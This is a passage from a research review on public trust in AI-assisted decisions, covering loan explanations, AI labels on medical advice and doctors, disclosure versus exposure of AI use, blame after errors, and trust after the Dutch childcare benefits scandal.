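| Correct judgements, all five cases | 82% | −3 points | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Spotted failure to consider relevant factors | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Thought the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about challenging an error | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People preferred the fuller explanations and felt more confident with them, but made worse judgements. Nearly everyone noticed the wrong data, whatever they had read, but the fuller explanations made people worse at spotting errors in the algorithm's reasoning. Only 31% of those who saw the rule challenged the refusal that failed to consider income, compared with the 50% expected by chance. All four groups did equally well on the two correct decisions, so the control group was not simply more inclined to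 challenge decisions.

Belton and colleagues suggest that people who can see the rule check whether the bank followed it and stop asking whether the rule is sensible. They offer this as a hypothesis, since they did not design the experiment to test it. It fits the results well, particularly the 12-point drop in spotting reliance on one factor when only the rule was added.

The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it can't show that explaining is worse than saying nothing. The researchers also counted a refusal as wrong if it disagreed with their own simple model of who would miss a payment in the next year. A cautious lender might have good reasons to refuse somebody with a recent debt collection, whatever their income, and a participant could reasonably accept that refusal. A safer reading of the finding is that explanations made people defer more to the algorithm's logic.

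Real applicants could do better because they know their own finances, or worse because nobody pays them for finding the algorithm's mistakes or warns them that it makes any.

People may also take in little of what a letter tells them. The letter said plainly that the tool did not decide alone, but only 46% of the control group correctly picked that the algorithm flagged risky applications for a person to review. Among those shown the full rule, about a third did. A bank that relies on that sentence to reassure people can expect many of them to miss it.

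Participants thought Kim's loan explanation, which listed how much each factor counted, was fairer than no explanation, but it was much like the ones that made people worse at spotting flawed reasoning. When Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people in a preliminary study what they would want to contest about a refused home loan, 28 named the factors behind the decision and the weight given to them. The fuller explanations made people less likely to challenge these same things. If a bank chose its letter by asking customers which one felt fairest or most informative, it could end up with the letter that produces the fewest justified appeals, and might mistake the lack of appeals for trust.

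### How much the result itself matters

None of this accounts for whether the applicant gets the loan, which is what she cares about most. In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of the result with the effect of openness about the process. The researchers, from a German university, ran an online experiment with 929 people on four cases in which AI decided who got what. They varied whether the result was favourable and how much information people received about the AI's process (little, moderate or a great deal). They measured perceived fairness, trust, acceptance and willingness to use the system.

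A favourable result was the strongest predictor of all four outcomes. The researchers had expected a moderate amount of information to work best, on the theory that too much would overwhelm people. Instead they found evidence against any overall effect of transparency, not just a lack of evidence for one. The effect did depend on whether people saw the task as mechanical or as needing human qualities.

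This seems to contradict Tyler's Californian research, in which the fairness of the procedure predicted acceptance of court decisions and a favourable outcome did not. The findings may differ because Tyler held fairness ratings constant. If a good result makes people think the procedure was fair, as Esch and colleagues found, then holding those ratings constant removes some of the result's influence. Esch and colleagues assigned the result at random, so they could measure its whole effect.

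Still, their experiment doesn't show that appeals are unimportant, because it varied information about the process and nobody in their cases could challenge a decision. Martin and Waldman's surveys did include appeals, and the effect of a bad result depended on the kind of decision. A bad result lowered perceived legitimacy by 60 points for adverts and music, but by 27 points for hiring and insurance, which are closer to a loan. That is not far above the 22 points that an appeal added after a bad result across all five kinds of decision.

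A bank can't approve everybody, so the useful comparison is among people it has refused. They may value an appeal mainly as a second chance at the money, which would explain why it added almost nothing for people who already had a good result. If so, the value of an appeal depends partly on the hope of a better result, and it should fall once applicants learn that appeals rarely succeed.

John's hearing suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Participants knew that he had lost, but still thought the process fairer when he had been able to speak. The hearing raised ratings by only about 5% of the length of the scale, though, compared with 11% for the appeal after a bad result. Because the scales and cases differ so much, this is only a hint that people value a chance to be heard, and value a chance to win rather more.

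Kim's story and the FCA's letters both stopped at the offer of an appeal. Records of real decisions are a better guide to how often refused applicants appeal and lose, or never appeal.

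## Experiments on labelling AI involvement

Everyone who read about Kim's loan or the FCA's credit card letters knew that an algorithm was involved. A real applicant may not know unless the bank tells her, and an AI label could change how she sees a refusal before she reaches the reasons or the appeal route. The cleanest test gives people the same work and varies only what they read about who produced it. In the best experiments of this kind, which are about medical advice, an AI label slightly reduces trust.

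### The same medical advice under three labels

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed participants four short exchanges from an online health service. In each one, somebody asked about a problem, such as acid reflux or giving up smoking, and received an answer. A third of participants read that a physician had written the answers, a third that an AI chatbot had, and a third that a physician and AI had produced them together. All three groups saw the same answers, which ChatGPT had drafted and a physician had edited, so only the "human plus AI" label was true.

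The first experiment had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities, recruited through Prolific. Those who saw either AI label rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic than those who saw the "human" label, with a Cohen's d between 0.26 and 0.29. This means someone in the "human" group had about a 58% chance of giving a higher rating than someone in one of the AI groups. Answers labelled "human plus AI", which indicated that a physician was involved, were rated no better than those labelled "AI".

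The same pattern appeared among 1,230 UK adults who matched the population on age, gender and ethnicity. These participants also reported how willing they would be to follow the advice, and both AI labels lowered that willingness (d ≥ 0.31).

The labels did not change how easy people found the answers to understand, so participants did not simply rate everything about the AI-labelled answers lower. Readers can see whether a text is clear, but they have to guess whether medical advice is reliable and whether anyone behind it cared, so a label can influence those judgements more. Every group read the same words, so the advice itself cannot justify the differences in ratings. But participants could not know that, and people who cannot check medical advice may reasonably use its source as a clue.

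The British experiment's only measure of what participants did, as opposed to what they said, was whether they clicked a button at the end to save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. In the "human" group 19.3% did so, compared with 18.5% in the "AI" group and 22.9% in the "human plus AI" group, and neither AI group differed significantly from the "human" group. With 410 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference is between five and six percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest fall. Still, nothing suggests that people avoided the AI services whose advice they had just rated lower. Saving a link takes almost no effort, and people may do it out of curiosity about a chatbot, so the figures are little evidence of whether they would follow its advice.

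### Doctors who mention AI

A label on a doctor invites conclusions about the person as well as the advice. In January 2025, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults adverts for fictional family doctors. One group saw adverts that left AI out. The others saw adverts that mentioned using AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 5:

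| Rating | No mention of AI | AI for administration | AI for diagnosis | AI for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Mentioning any of the three uses of AI lowered every rating, and the ratings did not differ reliably between the uses. Willingness to book an appointment fell most, with a d of 0.28 when the AI was used for administration and about 0.4 for the other two uses. Someone who saw no mention of AI had about a 61% chance of being more willing to book than someone who read about AI diagnosis.

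Using AI for paperwork reduced trust almost as much as using it for diagnosis, which is odd because AI that handles records has no say in what the doctor decides. This may be partly because the study used adverts. An advert makes only a few claims, so a reader may wonder why this doctor chose to boast about AI. A sentence in a consent form or letter would be less likely to raise that question.

The same group ran a similar experiment with 1,030 US adults in November 2025 but changed the comparison (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*). Half the participants saw adverts stating that the practice used AI tools for diagnostics and therapy, and the other half saw adverts stating that it never did. The researchers wanted an unambiguous baseline, because people who see no mention of AI may assume different things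 about whether the doctor uses it.

Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less competent and less warm. The warmth rating was an average of seven qualities, including trustworthiness. Participants were also less willing to book an appointment or follow the treatment plan, and more inclined to seek a second opinion. The published test statistics imply effect sizes (Cohen's d) of about 0.4 for warmth, 0.5 for competence and 0.6 for making an appointment.

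These losses are larger than those of January 2025, but they do not show that Americans had turned against AI in medicine. Each person rated three doctors, and averaging three ratings removes some of the noise, which raises d. The comparison also combines any loss from "we use AI" with any gain from "we never use AI". A practice that already uses an AI tool cannot truthfully say it never does, so it can only choose between disclosing and saying nothing. The earlier experiment is the better guide to that choice.

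*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Long, Oyewole and colleagues, 2025) reports a December 2024 experiment with 1,500 US adults, using social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. On a seven-point credibility scale, posts that denied using AI scored 0.23 points higher than posts that disclosed it, while posts that did not mention AI scored 0.16 points higher than those that disclosed it. The difference between denying AI use and not mentioning it could easily be due to chance, so it is uncertain how much a denial adds.

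The doctor's age, gender and race made little difference to the penalty for using AI. Participants under 45 penalised AI-using doctors more than older participants did on almost every measure, although younger people are probably more familiar with AI. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs confirming, but it is a reason to doubt that the penalty will disappear just because people get used to AI.

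Participants also said they would travel less far, wait fewer days and pay less to see an AI-using doctor. The effect on payment was the smallest (d of about 0.2). These are all stated intentions about fictional doctors, and patients' actual decisions when a clinic asks them to consent to AI note-taking are a better test.

### What the doctor uses AI for

The loss of trust is less consistent when researchers describe a consultation than when they use adverts, which leave readers to imagine how the doctor works with AI. For *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust* (2024), Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues invited all 860 members of a patient panel at a hospital in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in April 2019, and 398 took part. Some imagined being the parents of a newborn in intensive care who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The others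 imagined having rheumatoid arthritis. A doctor recommended a treatment, either alone or with the help of an AI system.

The AI system made no difference to trust in the arthritis case. In the newborn case, the doctor's median rating fell from 6.3 to 6.0 out of 7 for integrity and from 5.8 to 5.6 for competence, but neither fall was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that AI does no harm to trust. With about 92 people in each group, the newborn case had a margin of error of roughly ±0.29 on the effect size d, so it could easily have missed a loss as large as the one caused by the labels on medical advice.

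Women who read the newborn case rated the doctor with the AI system lower on competence and integrity, while men did not. But that result comes from 94 women, and the researchers tested five characteristics of participants, which makes a chance finding more likely. All the participants had volunteered for the hospital's research panel, and they trusted the doctor highly in every version.

Two German experiments better explain when AI support lowers trust. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked participants to imagine four visits to an unfamiliar eye doctor. In one, the doctor worked without AI. In another, AI highlighted features in the eye images and the doctor interpreted them (descriptive support). In a third, AI also suggested a diagnosis for the doctor to review (diagnostic support).

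In the first experiment, with 489 people in March and April 2025, trust in the medical decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 with descriptive AI support and 5.00 with diagnostic AI support. Only diagnostic support differed reliably from the other two conditions. Willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not change significantly, so a patient might trust a decision somewhat less and still follow the advice.

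Some participants wrote that the doctor should form an opinion before seeing the AI's, and the second experiment tested this with 570 people between June and October 2025. In half of the versions with AI, the doctor looked at the AI output together with the medical images. In the other half, the doctor gave an assessment first and looked at the AI output afterwards. The published model implies these average ratings of trust in the decisions:

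| When the doctor looked at the AI output | Descriptive support | Diagnostic support |
|---|---|---|
| Together with the images | 5.51 | 4.87 |
| After giving an assessment | 5.54 | 5.36 |

Diagnostic support lowered scores by 0.64 points when the doctor saw the suggestion from the start, but by only 0.18 when the doctor judged first, a drop that was not statistically significant. This fits the preference Kirchberger found for doctors who decide before they consult AI.

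People have good reason to care whether a doctor makes a judgement before or after seeing the AI's suggestion, since a doctor who sees the suggestion first may adopt its mistakes. Trust that depends on this order is therefore closer to warranted trust than a reaction to the word "AI". Patients can also see the order for themselves if the doctor speaks before turning to the screen.

But the participants were mostly part-time students with jobs, their average age was about 25, and some had trouble following the distinction. The researchers excluded 13% of respondents in the second experiment for wrongly recalling whether the doctor had judged first. Including them did not change the results.

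Explaining specifically what AI does might even raise people's opinions of a doctor. *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* (Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Nurek and Kostopoulou in which 730 UK adults were more satisfied with doctors who used a diagnostic aid and more likely to recommend them. The aid listed possible diagnoses and recommended a test to rule out a serious disease, so participants could see how the patient benefited.

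In their own experiment, Kühne and colleagues varied four features of a hospital's AI system and surveyed a random sample of 3,030 people in Germany. Reliability mattered most, explaining up to 10.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with up to 4% for transparency and less than 2% each for cost and the system's independence from doctors. This suggests that a label stating only that AI was involved omits important information, because it doesn't tell patients how reliable the system is.

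### Police, agencies and the state

The loss of trust depends on which public body uses AI. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions* (Collins and Jones, 2023) reports one-question online surveys run between July 2020 and April 2021. Some people rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the people in charge of American police precincts to do what is best for society. Others answered the same question about police precincts "that use Artificial Intelligence systems". The surveys made the same comparison for companies, hospitals and government agencies, and between 730 and 873 people answered each question.

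| Institution | Trust with no mention of AI | Trust when it uses AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 | −0.8 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 | −0.4 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 | −0.4 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 | +0.2 |

Part of the loss of trust may have little to do with AI. When Collins and Jones replaced AI with implicit bias training, which is meant to make staff aware of prejudices they don't notice, trust in companies fell slightly more than it had with AI, and trust in the police fell by half a point. Mentioning smartphone apps also lowered trust in companies. Asking about a single practice may remind people of any controversy around it. For the police in 2020, that controversy may well have been over facial recognition, which several states had restricted.

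The small rise for government agencies puzzled the researchers, who suggest that Americans may trust their government even less than they trust AI. That would fit the Chinese quarantine study, in which officials' involvement made a decision seem less reasonable, but it is a guess based on one institution out of four. The questions were about institutions in general, so the results do not show how people would react to an AI label on a decision about their own taxes or benefits.

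Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, came closer to such decisions. They had about 1,200 UK adults read descriptions of how the state handles tax, welfare claims and bail. One version described the work as officials do it now. Another described AI doing routine parts of it and stressed the benefits. Three more versions repeated the description of benefits and each added a paragraph on a different risk: that the state would come to depend on AI and lose its own expertise, that people might be unable to challenge AI decisions fully, or that nobody could see how the AI reached them.

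Reading only about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also increased people's sense that they were losing control over government decisions by 0.36 points. Reading about any one of the three risks lowered trust below its level in the version with officials and raised the sense of lost control from 4.14 to about 5.4. About two-thirds of the people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

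No version simply stated that AI was involved, so the experiment cannot show the effect of a plain label. The rise in trust may be a response to the promise of better service. The experiment does show that people's reactions depend heavily on what accompanies the word "AI".

The fall in trust also does not justify leaving out the risks. People who cannot challenge a decision have good reason to trust the system less, and a text that mentions only benefits gains trust by omitting this. In a pre-test with 301 people, those who read that AI decisions were hard to contest agreed 0.9 points less that they could effectively challenge unfair treatment by the state. Conversely, in the experiments on appeal routes, offering an appeal made a decision seem fairer. A government could be honest without losing this trust by creating an appeal route that works and describing it.

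### Loans and other decisions about money

In *Trust in artificial intelligence*, Orbán and Stefkovics (2025) asked 2,100 people in Hungary about medical diagnoses, hiring, transport and financial investments. Participants trusted decisions with human involvement more than automated AI decisions, except for investments. People who understood AI well or worried little about privacy lost less trust.

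The exception for investments may not extend to credit scoring, even though both rely on numbers, because investors use the machine to make money for themselves, while it judges loan applicants. In *Do Customers Exhibit Algorithm Aversion in Bank Loan Approvals?*, Xu and Qi found that bank customers generally preferred decisions by human loan officers, whom they saw as more humane and trustworthy. Customers accepted the algorithm more readily when they could understand how it reached its decision.

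People's reactions to a decision can differ from their preferences about who should make it. *Thumbs Up or Down*, by Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, reports ten studies of companies that accepted or rejected customers' applications. Customers reacted less positively to an acceptance from an algorithm than to one from a person, but the difference was smaller for rejections. *How do customers feel about algorithms*, a Penn Today article from one researcher's university, says rejected customers were equally unhappy whether a person or an algorithm had decided. The results contradicted managers' predictions.

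Perhaps an approval feels like a compliment when it comes from a person but not from a machine, while a refusal hurts no matter who sends it. If so, an AI label does more harm in an approval letter than in a refusal letter. The right to appeal, by contrast, helped mainly after a bad result in Martin and Waldman's surveys. In a bank's refusal letters, the label may therefore do less harm, and the right to appeal more good, than surveys of all its customers would suggest.

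People may care more about what information an algorithm uses than about whether an algorithm is used at all. In an experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) and the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, participants read about a bank that used an algorithm to decide who could have a loan. When participants learned that the algorithm used information that could stand in for characteristics such as gender or ethnicity, 15.5% more of them punished the bank financially than when they read a neutral description. They were reacting to something that might make the decisions unfair, which an AI label alone would not have told them.

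### Disclosing AI use or being found out

The experiments described so far mostly compare telling people about AI use with leaving them unaware of it. Outside an experiment, a journalist, a former employee or a customer may reveal an organisation's undisclosed AI use later, and the organisation then has to explain why it did not mention it.

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants on people and firms that disclose their use of AI. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms disclosed AI use in adverts, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Mentioning AI lowered the trustworthiness of the American family doctors by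 only 6% to 7%. These percentages depend on the scale and on the starting level of trust, so the comparison is rough. But it makes sense that people would react more strongly when AI does something they think they are paying a person to do.

Schilke and Reimann's own explanation is similar. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), they write that people still expect human effort in writing, thinking and innovating, so work seems less legitimate when AI takes part. They examined the idea in more detail in a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, using written interviews and a vignette experiment. Disclosure made the person's way of working seem less typical, then made the person seem less committed to the job, and then less authentic, which lowered trust.

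If this explanation is right, the penalty should be smaller where people regard AI as the normal way to do the work. Customers may already see credit scoring that way, though the researchers did not test this. The researchers also say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common.

Trust still fell when people used softer wording, disclosing that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output. Long and colleagues likewise found that labelling a health post as "edited" by AI did no better than labelling it as "generated" by AI. They contrast this with research by Altay and Gilardi, in which the penalty disappeared once readers had a definition explaining that AI had played a limited part. A single word may be too little to change how readers imagine AI was used, but a fuller description takes up more space and attention.

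Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) found in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* that around two-thirds of the news readers in their study preferred detailed AI labels to one-line ones, and most of the others wanted to be able to get the details on demand. They conclude that not every AI label lowers trust, but that readers' wish for more transparency can conflict with their trust in the news.

In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the use of AI, further than when it was disclosed. Long and colleagues compared disclosure with exposure for a public body, the CDC. Their participants read four of the agency's posts on topics such as antibiotics and skin cancer. The posts were real and, as far as the researchers knew, made without AI. Some participants saw an AI label on each post. Others saw no label, then read at the end that news reports had found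 the CDC using generative AI for posts like these and choosing not to disclose it.

The label made the posts slightly less credible, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale (d ≈ 0.2), but did not harm the CDC's own reputation. Participants who learned about the AI afterwards rated the agency's trustworthiness 0.50 points lower than those who saw the label from the start (d ≈ 0.35). The news reports accused the CDC of concealment as well as AI use, so the 0.50-point difference reflects both, as it would in a real exposure.

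Participants who saw the label did not rate the CDC as reliably more transparent than those who saw nothing about AI. In Waldman and Martin's study of public bodies, notice of a computer program did raise legitimacy, but every participant already knew that a program made the decisions, so a body that gave no notice looked as though it was withholding this from citizens. Their comparison is more like the one between labelling a post and being found to have used AI without saying so. In both comparisons, the organisation that told people did better.

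People who saw the label also learned less from the posts. Long and colleagues write that they retained 17% less information, but the 17% is a reduction in the odds of a correct answer. Participants answered about 79% of the questions correctly on average, so 17% lower odds would mean about 76%, or roughly a quarter of a question fewer out of eight. The label had no detectable effect on how often people clicked for more information, but clicks were so rare that the label could have halved or doubled the odds of clicking.

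Given these results, an organisation that hides its use of AI risks losing more trust than a label would have lost it. Suppose an AI label lowers every customer's trust in a bank by 0.2 points, while exposure of hidden AI use lowers it by 0.7 points among customers who hear about it. Silence then loses less trust on average unless more than two in seven customers find out. A bank that expects to keep its secret therefore has a reason to say nothing, whatever customers say in surveys about honest labels. The two losses also deserve different responses, because the word "algorithm" doesn't show customers how well the bank scores applications, while discovering that the bank hid the algorithm gives them evidence about its honesty.

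## Studies of error: who is blamed and whether trust returns

Any scoring system a bank uses will sometimes refuse the wrong person, and somebody usually takes the blame. In the Chinese experiments on accountability and effectiveness, accountability mattered most when a decision brought the citizen a loss, so having an accountable party should matter a good deal after a mistake. But researchers who study errors have mostly measured blame, fairness or legal liability, and seldom trust.

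### Judges who follow an algorithm or override it

Legal scholars worry that officials can use an algorithm to avoid blame. Harry Surden describes a judge who frees a defendant despite a high risk score. If the defendant reoffends, the score is in the record, so it is safer for the judge to follow the algorithm. Albright found that in Kentucky, a lenient algorithmic recommendation made lenient bail about 50% more likely in borderline cases. She suspects that judges expect part of the blame for a mistake to fall on the recommendation.

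Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether the public would excuse a judge for a decision that led to a death. In 2021 they asked 2,765 US adults to read about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation. The driver then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In one version the judge decided alone. In the others the judge had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either followed a recommendation for probation or rejected one for prison. Participants rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10.

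The judge who followed the algorithm received more blame than the judge who decided alone, by 9% of the length of the scale. The judge who overrode it also received more, by about 6%. Participants blamed the algorithm too, but this did not reduce the blame they gave the judge. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a probation officer made no reliable difference. All these effects were small (d between 0.16 and 0.28), and none changed people's willingness to vote for the judge. When the researchers repeated the main comparisons with 1,423 people in March 2022, the differences were in the same direction but could have been due to chance. These results suggest that the algorithm neither protected the judge from blame nor added much to it.

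The second experiment also suggests why following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. Participants who read that the judge had followed it were more likely to say that the judge should have relied on personal judgement, and those who said so assigned more blame. One participant wrote, "They hold the office." When the judge overrode the algorithm, participants who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33% more than those who trusted experts least.

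The story included only one kind of mistake, releasing a dangerous person. A judge can also mistakenly jail a harmless person, but nobody can observe what that person would have done if free.

By contrast, Chinese participants in the experiment reported in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information* blamed the authorities less when AI had made the wrong decision or helped to make it. In the American study, participants could blame a judge who visibly made the decision in every version, whereas the Chinese participants were blaming government authorities in general. Using an algorithm may reduce the blame placed on an institution but not on an identifiable person who had the final say. The countries and the kinds of decision also differ, so this is only one possible explanation. If it is right, an agency that mentions AI after an error may be giving itself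 the kind of excuse Nissenbaum warned about, blaming the computer.

The Chinese participants blamed the authorities more when they learned how deserving the victims were. People usually hear about real scandals through the stories of particular families, so they may assign more blame after a real failure than after reading a bare description of an error.

### A wrongly refused benefit

People can think a process is unfair without being clear about whom to blame. *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) examined whether they would do anything about it. The study, done for the American research organisation RAND, gave a representative sample of 5,000 US adults two stories each to read. In the first, an employer turned down a well-qualified applicant after a video interview. In the second, a state agency wrongly flagged an eligible person's unemployment claim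 as possible fraud and refused it. Either an AI algorithm or human staff made each decision.

The second story resembles a real case in Michigan, where the state's automated system, MiDAS, produced thousands of false fraud findings between 2013 and 2015. The state was still trying to correct them years later.

The researchers then asked people to imagine being the applicant and say what they would do. The middle three rows of the table include only people who thought the process unfair. The last row multiplies the first two to give a share of everyone who read that version.

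| | Job: AI | Job: human | Benefit: AI | Benefit: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the process unfair | 65% | 23% | 70% | 42% |
| Of these, likely to complain or appeal | 49% | 46% | 87% | 80% |
| Of these, likely to join a class action | 48% | 42% | 61% | 56% |
| Of these, likely to file a lawsuit alone | 25% | 28% | 43% | 41% |
| Thought it unfair and likely to complain or appeal | 32% | 11% | 61% | 33% |

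Treyger and colleagues found little sign that people gave up on challenging an algorithm because they could not tell who was responsible for it. People who thought the process unfair were about as likely to act against an algorithm as against a human, or slightly more likely.

That comparison understates the difference, because far more people thought the algorithm unfair. Among all participants, about three times as many thought the AI recruiter unfair and expected to complain as did so with the human recruiter. The last row leaves out people who thought the process fair but might still complain. The figures also measure only intentions, and an imaginary complaint takes no time or money to file.

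In the benefits story, only 42% thought the human process was unfair, although the agency had made a mistake. Treyger and colleagues suggest that people allow humans some errors but treat an algorithm's error as evidence that the whole process is flawed. In the same story, 72% of those who read about the algorithm thought it might make too many wrong decisions, compared with 56% of those who read about officials. Part of the gap in perceived unfairness comes from reading two stories in a row. Among people whose first story was about a human recruiter, 65% thought the benefits algorithm was unfair, compared with 74% of those whose first story was about an AI recruiter.

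In Waldman and Martin's study of public bodies, by contrast, additional mistakes lowered the legitimacy of human decision-makers more than that of algorithms. Their participants knew how often each decision-maker was wrong, whereas RAND's participants saw a single error and had to guess how common such errors were. An agency that publishes its error rate in advance might therefore face a milder reaction to a single mistake, although neither study tested this.

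### Who answers for a medical mistake

In an American survey published in 2021, the public was more likely than physicians to hold the physician responsible for an error in care that involved AI (66% versus 57%). Physicians were more likely than the public to hold the company that sold the system responsible (44% versus 33%), or the healthcare organisation (29% versus 23%). Respondents could evidently choose more than one party, since the public's answers add up to more than 100%.

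Doctors also disagree among themselves about who should be responsible. *Radiologist burnout* describes a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on physicians, found no clear consensus across countries.

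Mock-juror experiments test the narrower question of whether a particular doctor acted reasonably. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021) recruited a representative sample of US adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356. In the scenarios, an AI system advised a doctor on the dose of a chemotherapy drug for a woman with ovarian cancer. It recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every scenario. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less risk of liability.

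In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely mainly on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries.

| AI advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
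|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint on a seven-point scale.)

In every group, the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose was judged most harshly. That doctor had departed from both normal practice and the AI's advice, and the AI was right. Rejecting advice to give an unusual dose did not reliably protect the doctor, even though the patient received the normal treatment. These results give little support to legal scholars' expectation that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice.

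Tacconelli and colleagues present the American results as a replication, and the pattern is the same, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.90 points in 2020 (Cohen's d = 1.14) to 0.71 in 2023 (d of about 0.44). In 2020, someone who read about the doctor who accepted the advice had a 79% chance of giving a higher rating than someone who read about the doctor who rejected it. In 2023 the chance was about 62%. Americans may have become less inclined to defer to AI, or the difference may come from the samples, since the later study excluded nearly half of its American participants and the earlier one about a third.

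People can also be much more likely to blame a doctor for missing something that an AI found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists whose patients were suing them. In one case, where the radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain, 56% sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

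Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong when it reported a scan as clear. Among those who read that both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information cut the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right, and sympathise more with the radiologist once they know it doesn't. The information that shifted blame here was about the system's accuracy, not about who is responsible for it.

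The order in which the doctor and the AI assess a case also matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment in which 282 mock jurors considered another missed brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's warning already in view, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it before seeing the warning and again afterwards. German participants in the experiments by Schaffernak and colleagues also trusted an eye doctor more if the doctor made a judgment before looking at the AI's diagnosis. Judging first therefore seems to increase trust in a doctor before any error and reduce blame after one. But AJMC (2026) notes that it is unknown whether reading twice would help when the AI misses the problem.

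These findings don't predict verdicts precisely, because most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, and real jurors would hear opposing experts on whether the doctor should have trusted the AI. Still, as Tobia and colleagues note, lawyers consider what a jury would probably do when they negotiate settlements. Doctors' expectations about liability also affect their choices. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021) write in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* that doctors are more likely to rely on AI, even when its advice seems counterintuitive, if the law shields them when they use it.

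### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The experiments stop once participants have assigned blame, so they can't show whether trust returns after someone takes responsibility. Two large failures of automated government systems give some idea, although neither is a controlled test.

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, sometimes over minor mistakes. It used a risk-scoring system to help choose which claims to check. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes.

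A parliamentary committee reported on the injustice in December 2020, and the whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, years after the first parents lost their money. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, went on to lead the next government. In February 2024, a second parliamentary inquiry described those involved as "blind to people, blind to justice" in its report.

Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in Parliament at 10-year low* gives the share of people who trusted parliament and politicians in each quarter:

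| Quarter | Parliament | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2020, before the pandemic | 44% | 32% |
| October–December 2020, committee reports | 58% | 43% |
| January–March 2021, cabinet resigns | 53% | 40% |
| April–June 2021 | 41% | 33% |
| October–December 2021 | 35% | 28% |
| October–December 2022 | 25% | 21% |

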